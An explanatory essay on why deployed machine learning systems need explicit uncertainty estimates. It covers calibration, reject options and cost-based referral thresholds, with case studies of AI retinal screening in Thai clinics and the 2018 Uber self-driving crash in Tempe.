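# Why deployed machine learning systems need explicit uncertainty about their inputs, internal state, environment and outputs

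## What it means to handle uncertainty explicitly

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Once it is deployed, people and other machines act on its results. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, for example, and cars use them to find pedestrians. Some of the results are wrong, and uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to estimate how wrong they may be and in which cases. It produces explicit uncertainty, which is a quantity that the system computes and passes on to show how far an estimate may be off. This can be a probability, a range, a set of options or an "indeterminate" flag.

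Suppose a classifier, a system that sorts its inputs into categories, outputs only the label "healthy" or "diseased" for each patient. A plainly healthy patient and one for whom the evidence stood at 51 to 49 both get the label "healthy". A nurse who sees only the label can't tell them apart, so any extra caution must go to both or neither. If a probability comes with the label, the nurse can send the 51-to-49 patient for another test and let the other go home. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, applies the same reasoning to a car that slows down in fog and to a lender's model that passes unusual loan applications to an analyst.

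CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* as systems that "know what they don't know". Such a system could be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. This requires an uncertainty estimate that is roughly right and a way for that estimate to change what happens next. For example, a car that estimates its uncertainty in fog will slow down in response only if engineers have connected that estimate to the brakes.

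### Four places where uncertainty enters

The input may be poor, as when someone searches an online shop for a pair of shoes using a blurred photo. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, points out that an ordinary search algorithm still returns the most likely product, which is usually a bad suggestion. With a confidence estimate, the app can ask for another photo or show several products that might match.

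A system's internal state, which includes its learned parameters and its running estimate of the situation, may be wrong. For example, when a car loses the satellite signal in a tunnel, a navigation app may keep moving the dot along the road at the last measured speed. After two minutes the dot looks as precise as it did after two seconds, although the car may be stopped in traffic half a mile back. The app could show this uncertainty by drawing a circle around the dot that grows until the signal returns.

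The environment may have changed. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained mostly on daylight video that then has to drive at night. The cameras work and the pictures are as good as night pictures get, but they differ from the training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

The output may also be false, even when the input is clear and the relevant facts have not changed. Soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a user asked it to name the fastest marine mammal. According to CSET, it answered the peregrine falcon, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon.

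It helps to distinguish uncertainty about inputs, internal state, environment and outputs because the remedies differ. Taking a new photo can fix a blurred input, but it won't correct a chatbot that has learned false information about falcons. Uncertainty in one place can also cause uncertainty in another, and a single final confidence score may not show where the problem began.

### Open worlds and unknown unknowns

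In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Horvitz (2008) broadened the logical term "open world". Logicians use it for a world where a statement may be true whether or not any particular observer knows it. Horvitz used it for systems with some machinery for coping with incompleteness in their own representations and inferences. On this view, a simple reasoner in a complex universe will always have such gaps, and designers should assume them from the start.

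In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University separates known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its model leaves out. For a program that reads chest X-rays and has pneumonia on its list of diseases, whether a patient has pneumonia is a known unknown. COVID-19 was an unknown unknown for every such program in early 2020.

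Dietterich argues that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, for two reasons. First, nobody can list every precondition or consequence of an action. To start, a car needs fuel and a charged battery, but also no potato in the tailpipe. Second, even if somebody could list them all, a model of everything would need an enormous amount of training data, because, according to learning theory, error grows roughly with the model's complexity divided by the amount of data.

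His own group had this problem with insects, which biologists use to judge the health of a stream. The group trained a classifier on photographs of 54 kinds, and it did well on test images. But a net dragged through a real stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species. The classifier assigned every possible image to one of the 54 kinds, so it labeled every twig as an insect. The group then tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. At the threshold that made the two error rates equal, this method rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. It failed because the classifier calculated the probability of each kind on the assumption that the object was one of the 54. Those probabilities added up to one, which left no probability for anything else.

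Deep networks have improved on this, though less than one might hope. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, argues that they mostly detect the absence of familiar features, so they can flag an elephant as novel because its trunk is hidden yet still classify one with wings as an elephant. Foundation models, which are very large and trained on all the data developers can find, can represent nearly everything their designers know about, and he thinks this greatly improves the chances of detecting novelty. He adds that what they have learned may be unreliable, and he lists verifiable uncertainty estimates among the field's remaining needs.

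A system can be robust without explicit uncertainty, and Dietterich himself gives an example. SATzilla is a program for logic problems that ask whether any assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. It runs two quick solvers and, if they fail, picks one of seven others. On a benchmark of 1,490 problems, it solved 92% within the 20 minutes allowed for each, against 80% for the best single solver in the comparison. It did this without reasoning explicitly about its uncertainty over which solver was best. This was possible because a solver can check a solution as soon as it finds one. A program that labels a medical scan "tumour" has no similar way to check its answer against the image.

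### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians also divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more or better data could reduce it.

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with an image of a partly covered handwritten number that could be 41 or 11. Training on a million more images would not change the odds. Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. One photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, shows a desk with a monitor and a coffee mug on it. Its official label is "desk", but "monitor" and "coffee mug" are also permitted answers and are equally correct.

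Epistemic uncertainty is what the data leave unresolved. For example, many different lines can separate two clusters of points. They all classify the existing points the same way, but their classifications of a new point far from both clusters differ, and that difference is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles, which are sets of several models, use this measure directly by comparing the models' predictions.

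The distinction determines where effort should go. Paying people to label more half-covered numbers is a waste, but paying them to label night-time driving scenes may be worthwhile. The distinction also matters when the system refers images to a doctor, who may do no better with a blurred image because the blur is still there, but may recognise a rare disease at once in a clear one.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what input the system received. Mucsányi and colleagues note that many ambiguous thumbnails would probably be unambiguous to someone who could see the real object, so a second, sharper photo can remove uncertainty that no amount of training data would. They also describe separating the two kinds of uncertainty in a working model as an open research problem. Many systems report only the combined figure, which is the probability that the prediction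 is correct.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it gives 80% turn out true. The simplest way to measure calibration is to group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It assigns 90% confidence to 600 of them and gets 480 (80%) right, a gap of ten percentage points. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 400 and gets 240 (60%) right, so the gap is zero. The weighted average gap is six percentage points.

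Calibration is different from accuracy, and a model can have either one without the other. If a disease affects one patient in ten, a program that outputs "10%" for everybody is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell patients apart. A program that is right 95% of the time but attaches 99.9% confidence to every answer is quite accurate but poorly calibrated. A reader who believed the 99.9% would expect one error in a thousand answers and would get fifty.

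Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, provided new cases resemble those examples.

### Acting, refraining or referring

Once a system has a probability and its owners have assigned a loss to each mistake, it can choose an action by arithmetic. An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the system chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. For example, suppose a clinic can clear a patient, treat them, or refer them to a specialist. The loss is 100 for clearing someone who is ill, 10 for treating someone who is well, and 4 for a referral in either case. The probability of disease is p.

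| Action | Cost if ill | Cost if well | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Treat | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Refer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Clearing the patient is better than referral when 100p is less than 4, which means the probability of illness, p, is below 4%. Treating is better than referral when 10(1 − p) is less than 4, which means p is above 60%. Between 4% and 60%, the clinic should refer. This range sits towards the low end because missing a disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy person. A patient with a 5% chance of being ill should therefore see the specialist, despite very probably being healthy.

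Without a specialist, the clinic would switch from clearing to treating when p reaches about 9%, where 100p equals 10(1 − p). At that threshold, either decision has an expected loss of about 9.1, which is also the most a referral can be worth. If referring carried a loss greater than 9.1, the referral band would disappear and the clinic should always decide for itself.

C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters, some of them too worn or smudged to identify. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) assigns a weight to the consequences of each decision and minimises the expected risk. Returning no answer became known as the reject option, and a standard version of the rule is named after Chow. In that version, a correct answer has a loss of 0, any error has a loss of 1 and a rejection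 has a loss of c. With two classes, the system predicts the positive class when its probability is above 1 − c, predicts the negative class when that probability is below c, and rejects in between (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If c is 0.2, the system answers only when one class has a probability above 80%.

In medicine, the two kinds of diagnostic error are rarely equally harmful. In an illustrative table, Mucsányi and colleagues assign a penalty of 10 to calling a diseased person healthy, 1 to calling a healthy person diseased, and 0.5 to answering "I don't know". To minimise the expected penalty, a system should answer "healthy" when the probability of disease is below 5%, "diseased" when it is above 50%, and "I don't know" in between.

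All of this assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model outputs 2% for each of a thousand patients, but 10% of them have the disease. Because 2% is below the threshold, the clinic clears them all. It expects to miss 20 cases, at a cost of 2,000, but it misses 100, at a cost of 10,000. Referring everyone would have cost 4,000 and treating everyone 9,000, so the clinic has chosen the worst of its three options despite following the rule correctly.

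The error did damage because it put the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold, not because it was large. If the model had put another group at 20% when the truth was 40%, it would have been off by twenty points instead of eight, but the clinic would have lost nothing because both figures call for a referral. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* makes the related point that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A small average calibration gap is therefore little reassurance, since it can include a harmful error just below 4%, while a large gap can be harmless.

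Exact probabilities would solve the problem, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that nobody has them in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The clinic in the example could correct the model's probabilities or lower its threshold for clearing patients, but to do either it would first have to find out what happened to the patients it cleared.

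The penalty of 4 for a referral may also be wrong. It has to account for the specialist's time, the patient's wait and the mistakes the specialist will still make, and it will rise as the backlog of referrals grows.

Minimising an average may not be the right goal. Dietterich mentions conservation plans whose expected result looks good although the species goes extinct a quarter of the time. One alternative is to choose the plan with the best conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of outcomes, say the worst tenth. In his illustration, this raises the average return in the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up much of the upside. He also reports a result by Shie Mannor and colleagues that planning this way is mathematically the same as planning against an adversary who may distort the model's probabilities by a limited amount. It therefore partly protects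 against wrong probabilities, which is relevant to the clinic's trouble with its 2%.

### Coverage and error

Many organisations cannot agree on costs like 100 and 10, but they know how many cases their specialists can see in a week. They can use Chow's second version of the problem, which fixes the share of rejections and minimises the error rate. A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the confidence required for an answer lowers coverage and should lower the error rate on the remaining answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes the curve of accuracy plotted against the rejection rate. If the cost of rejection changes, a user can read a new threshold off this curve without retraining.

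How much withholding answers lowers the error rate depends on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an operator withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. If those 200 include 60 of the errors, 40 remain in the other 800, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the 200 include only about 20 of the errors, and the error rate stays at about 10% even though the operator has withheld a fifth of the answers.

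Better calibration does not necessarily improve how a model ranks its cases. The usual repair for a miscalibrated model rescales its scores after training without changing their order, and Rabanser proves that such a repair cannot remove ranking errors. If a model gives its lowest scores to the wrong cases, those cases will still have the lowest scores afterwards, even though the scores are better calibrated. The expected-cost rule still needs calibrated scores, because its thresholds are probabilities.

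A low error rate at reduced coverage can also make the combined work of the model and the specialists look better than it is. The rate counts a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment as one error each, and it excludes any mistakes the specialists make on the withheld cases. If the scores are informative, those cases are harder than average, so the specialists should expect to make more mistakes on them than on their usual work.

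The coverage figure also doesn't show whose cases go unanswered. Rabanser shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group of people while keeping its overall accuracy high. A lender could turn those people away and blame the model's uncertainty. As a defence, Rabanser proposes that an auditor check the model's calibration, because artificially lowered confidence no longer matches how often the model is right. The defence also includes a way to verify that the confidence the operator reports is the confidence the model produced.

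## Eye screening in Thai clinics: images too poor to read

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and look for blocked or leaking vessels. Thailand has few specialists to examine the photographs. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) count 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half the specialists work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of diabetic patients in each region, but the programme reached fewer than half every year.

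Nurses take the photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how, under the old arrangement, nurses emailed normal-looking images to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks and typically heard back one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to say whether disease was present but didn't know how to judge its severity.

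Google Health installed a neural network in eleven clinics to give a result within ten minutes, while the patient was still there. Emma Beede, a researcher at the company, and her colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses there over eight months. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that lighting varied from clinic to clinic and affected image quality. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil and works best in a darkened room, because stray light can over-expose the centre of the image and leave the edges dark. Some clinics had no suitable room, and the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour.

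Google had trained the network on high-quality scans and had set it to reject any image below a certain standard to keep it accurate. It rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

### Who paid for a rejected photograph

Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or would lose a day's pay. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph. Some spent time retaking or editing images so the system would accept them. The system also had to upload each image over the clinic's internet connection, and one nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. while the staff screened only ten people in two hours.

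Some nurses even discouraged patients from taking part in the study. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* attributes this to worry about the time, cost and travel that an on-the-spot referral could involve. This worry applied to referrals for both suspected disease and bad photographs, but a referral for a bad photograph is harder to justify to a patient because nobody has found anything wrong.

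Rejecting a poor image avoided a diagnosis that might have been wrong, but the patient then had to travel, and the nurse had to retake the image and have an awkward conversation. Under the expected-cost rule, these burdens should count against a referral, but a measure of the model's accuracy does not include them.

The value of the journeys depends on how many of these patients were ill. Scotland's screening programme, in which people read the images, offers some evidence. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had unreadable photographs again. Among those with readable photographs the second time, about one in seven had the disease, although some may have developed it between the two visits. If Thai patients were similar,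 a nurse who thought a referral was unnecessary would usually have been right, but a clinic that sent all such patients home would have missed a good deal of disease.

### What a quality gate measures

A quality gate checks whether an image is good enough to use. *TrueImage* (2020) describes one for skin photographs that patients send to a dermatologist. It scores images for blur, poor lighting and poor framing, and detects blur quite well but the other two only moderately well. A gate for retinal images has to determine whether blur or darkness hides the parts of the eye needed for a diagnosis.

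Someone has to choose the cut-off score at which the gate rejects a photograph. At one setting, TrueImage rejected about half of the poor photographs and kept about 80% of the good ones. At a more lenient setting, it rejected only about 10% of the poor ones but kept more than 95% of the good ones. If a clinic took 1,000 photographs, 200 of them poor, the strict setting would reject about 100 poor photographs and 160 good ones. The lenient setting would reject about 20 poor photographs and fewer than 40 good ones. Good photographs can make up most of the rejections at either setting because there are more of them.

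The network that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested, an ensemble of ten models, scores whether an image is readable separately from what disease it shows. It outputs one number between 0 and 1 for whether the image is gradable, meaning good enough to diagnose from, and further numbers for each level of disease. A blurred photograph of a healthy eye should get a low gradability score. A sharp photograph of an eye on the border between mild and moderate disease should get a high one, with the disease scores split between the two levels. Taking another picture may fix the blurred photograph, but another picture of the borderline eye will look much the same, so that patient needs a more expert reader.

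The disease scores were informative in this second way. When the highest score was below 0.7, the network's specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) was much lower than the Thai graders', though it still caught more of the disease than they did. These images had all passed as readable, so a quality gate alone would not have flagged them for a second opinion.

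Sometimes a photograph is unclear because the patient's eye is cloudy. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of eye-screening systems in clinical use, found six studies in which cataracts or other opacities in the eye made images harder to read. A darker room or a fourth attempt won't help these patients. They should be referred, and a gate that reported the likely cause when it rejected an image would save the nurse from retaking it.

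### The images that accuracy studies leave out

A validation study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, published a year before the clinic study, had made the technology look ready. It compared the network with the Thai screening programme's usual graders on 29,943 photographs from the programme's archives. On 25,326 gradable images, the network detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders. Its specificity was 96%, slightly below their 98%.

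Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had first removed 4,595 images, about 15% of the total, because the network, the human grader or both had marked them as unreadable. This is a sensible way to measure how well a system diagnoses from usable images, but it leaves out what happens to patients whose images are unreadable. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusion may have inflated the network's results.

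Studies commonly exclude ungradable images. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022), from a hospital screening programme in Spain, kept 7,195 of 7,454 images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, cites a count of nearly 31 studies that left ungradable images out of their results. It adds that the studies it reviewed lacked data on such images, so the number of patients who dropped out because of them is unknown.

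Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have the disease, and 20 of them have unreadable photographs. A system that detects 97% of disease in readable images will find about 78 of the other 80 cases. The 20 patients with unreadable photographs have to make a second trip to be diagnosed. If they all go, the clinic finds 98 cases in total, and if half of them go, it finds 88, but the published figure is 97% either way.

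Half may be a realistic guess. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, attendance at the follow-up rose from 39.6% to 51.5% in a Rwandan trial when patients received their AI-supported referral results immediately, so nearly half still did not go. Patients whose photographs were rejected may have less reason to travel, because they have not been told that something looks wrong.

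The Thai validation also provides evidence for the gate. Specialists reviewed a sample of the images on which the network and the human grader disagreed about readability, and for retinopathy they agreed with the network 70.9% of the time. The nurses in the clinics may therefore have been too optimistic about some of the photographs the system rejected. This doesn't settle where the cut-off should be, because an image that is too poor to grade may still not justify sending a healthy-looking patient across the province.

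### Changing what follows a rejection

While the study was running, Google's team changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, and a patient had to travel only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The system's standard for rejecting images stayed the same. The change returned work to the specialists, whose shortage was the reason for installing the system, though looking at a photograph takes them less time than examining a patient.

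Retakes work best when the person holding the camera learns at once what went wrong. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (2022) tested the TrueImage gate on 98 patients, who could make up to four attempts at photographing their skin. They took 1.7 images each on average and spent an extra 30 seconds doing it. Thirteen never produced a photograph that passed, so the software submitted their best one, and nobody had to start again elsewhere because of a failed check. A retinal photograph is harder to repeat because it requires a nurse and a special camera, and the Thai nurses sometimes retook images without success.

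Photographing patients in a darkened room would prevent some of the failures, but a clinic can only do that if it has a spare room. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) blames the developers for not understanding how the clinics already worked, and argues that nurses and patients could have helped them avoid the problem. But Google's researchers had done fieldwork both before and after the system was installed, so visiting the clinics was evidently not enough to prevent it.

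A graded score could replace the hard cut-off. The network already computes a number for image quality, and the cut-off reduces it to a yes or a no. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), human checkers rated photographs as perfect, slightly flawed or unusable, but the analysis merged the first two groups. A clinic could keep the middle group separate, give those patients a provisional result and have a specialist confirm it later. MIT Technology Review reports that Google's team had a related idea, to train nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, and also considered adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect images.

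Simply lowering the standard for image quality is riskier. *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* suggests that even subtle losses of quality may have led its systems to miss some disease and raise some false alarms, and it recommends better automatic quality checks. In India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared three commercial-style systems on 500 eyes, 16 of which were unreadable by the reference standard. Two of the systems graded every eye, and one of those two reported retinopathy in 89% of them, when the true figure was about 27%. The 16 unreadable eyes cannot account for an error that large, but a clinic that judged the systems by how rarely they withheld a grade would have rated this one perfect.

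### Results since the clinic study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports prospective results from the Thai programme. Researchers followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites as they were screened, instead of using archived images. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard, and its specificity was practically the same as theirs. This is much stronger evidence for the quality of the diagnoses than the archive study.

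The study gives less detail about rejected images. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight and unreadable images. The study also excluded anyone for whom staff could not photograph either eye. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, puts the share of images rejected in the Thai study at 8% to 39%. In a commentary, Yuan and Lee (2022) call several of the system's supposed advantages "implied but unproven", including more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They also point out that patients referred by the system may not have access to specialist care.

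Recent figures from other countries vary just as widely. *Barriers and Enablers* reports that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable across several deployed systems. In another study it covers, the AI marked 36% as ungradable and an ophthalmologist only 16%. MDedge, a medical news site, reports a study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialist settings. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites about 4% for the 900-patient trial that led to the first US authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI. The gap within the MDedge study suggests that much of the variation comes from the room and the camera operator, so a clinic can't assume that its rejection rate will match the rate in a trial elsewhere.

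Thailand will soon need its own figure for the share of patients whose photographs are unreadable. The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (February 2025) reported a plan to screen around a million people in underserved communities over ten years. If a fifth of them had unreadable photographs, 200,000 people would need a retake, a specialist's review or a trip to another clinic.

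## The Tempe crash: a self-driving car that discarded what it had tracked

The Thai clinics' system could assess each photograph separately, but a self-driving car has to combine a stream of sensor readings into a running estimate of what is around it and where each object is going. That estimate can be wrong even when every sensor works.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and Uber's own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated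 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
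| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

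When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its history. The radar had estimated the woman's speed at first detection, but when the lidar labelled her "other" 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. It discarded her history again each time her label changed.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. 1.5 seconds before impact, it therefore planned a route around the pedestrian on the right, the side she was walking towards.

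The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict from someone's speed that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave that label to the woman the car hit. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The wrong label erased her past positions and also supplied a false destination, so keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. When a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal for a vehicle or a bicycle.

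### The path with and without the history

The NTSB's measurements are enough to make a rough version of the missing prediction. The road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Starting from the median, it had about 20 feet of left-turn lanes, two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane. The car was in the right-hand through lane, about 33 to 47 feet from the median.

The woman was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she was about 20 feet from the median and had just entered the left through lane. She had walked 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.9 feet per second. At its current speed, the car would cover the 243 feet to the point of impact in about 3.7 seconds. In that time she would walk another 22 feet, which would put her 42 feet from the median, near the middle of the car's lane.

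Without the earlier position, the software could not calculate a speed to project forward. It made one prediction that she would stay still at 20 feet, 13 feet clear of the car's lane when it arrived. It made another that she was a vehicle following the left lane, which would move her up the road but still leave her 13 feet clear. Neither prediction gave the software a reason to brake.

The measurements are approximate. If each position could be off by a foot either way, her predicted position when the car arrives ranges from about 36 to 47 feet. That whole range is in the car's lane, so even a track this imprecise would have shown the danger almost four seconds ahead.

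### One track, several possible labels

A more explicit representation would have kept a single track for the woman, with her position, her speed and a margin of error for each. The track would also have carried a separate probability for each possible label. If "vehicle" and "other" have nearly equal scores, a small change in the sensor data can reverse their order, and software that keeps only the higher-scoring label then treats the woman as a different object. With probabilities, the same change might move "vehicle" from 51% to 49%, and the track would continue.

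The track would also help the software classify the object. Suppose the object's shape alone suggests a 50% chance that it is a vehicle, 20% a bicycle, 10% a pedestrian and 20% something else. Suppose also that 1% of vehicles in a traffic lane move straight across it at walking pace, compared with 10% of bicycles, 50% of pedestrians and 10% of other objects. Multiplying each pair of figures and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 53% for a pedestrian, 21% each for a bicycle and something else, and 5% for a vehicle. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few seconds of movement can correct a poor first guess. Uber's software could not make this correction because it discarded the object's tracking history whenever it changed the label.

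The software that plans the car's route could then consider several paths at once, provided it receives the probabilities. It could slow the car before settling whether she was a cyclist or a pedestrian, since she was moving into the car's lane either way.

### The one-second delay

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. It could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, and could increase that deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software then held back its braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and look for another path, or let the operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator when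 the delay began.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and might have made an extreme manoeuvre to avoid it, which can itself cause an accident. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though sudden braking may not have caused them. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber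 for combining it with a design that would not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe.

The delay was the same for every emergency, whether the sensors had followed the object for more than four seconds or had only just detected it. False detections often vanish or jump about, while a real person moves steadily, so a continuous track would have helped to tell them apart. Uber could then have limited the delay to doubtful detections.

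By then, however, the car had lost most of its chance to avoid the crash. A rough calculation from Uber's braking limits suggests that it needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds it had little more than 70 feet left. Even without the delay, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. The delay mattered less than the preceding seconds, when the software was predicting that she would stay out of the way.

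### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. It did not name the tracking software as the probable cause. The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

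The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator. The Board also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

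In separate findings, the Board did conclude that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. This fits the case for explicit uncertainty, but better tracking isn't the only remedy, or even the simplest. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

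Explicit uncertainty might also have helped the operator. The repeated label changes were a sign that something was wrong, and an alert 3.8 seconds before impact would have left some time to look up and brake. But if labels changed as often around harmless objects, operators would have heard many false alerts and might have learned to ignore them. Uber would have had to measure how often false alerts occurred before relying on such a warning.

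### Uber's changes and its re-run of the crash

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's previous positions after relabeling the object and used them to predict its path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Neither change requires a full probabilistic model. A program can store past positions without calculating probabilities, and in Tempe those positions contained most of the missing information. Probabilities would still help the software decide how much to slow down when the possible paths diverge.

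Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. If the overall braking limit stayed the same, these changes would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to the low 20s in miles per hour, even if the software had detected the emergency as late as it did. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car.

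The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

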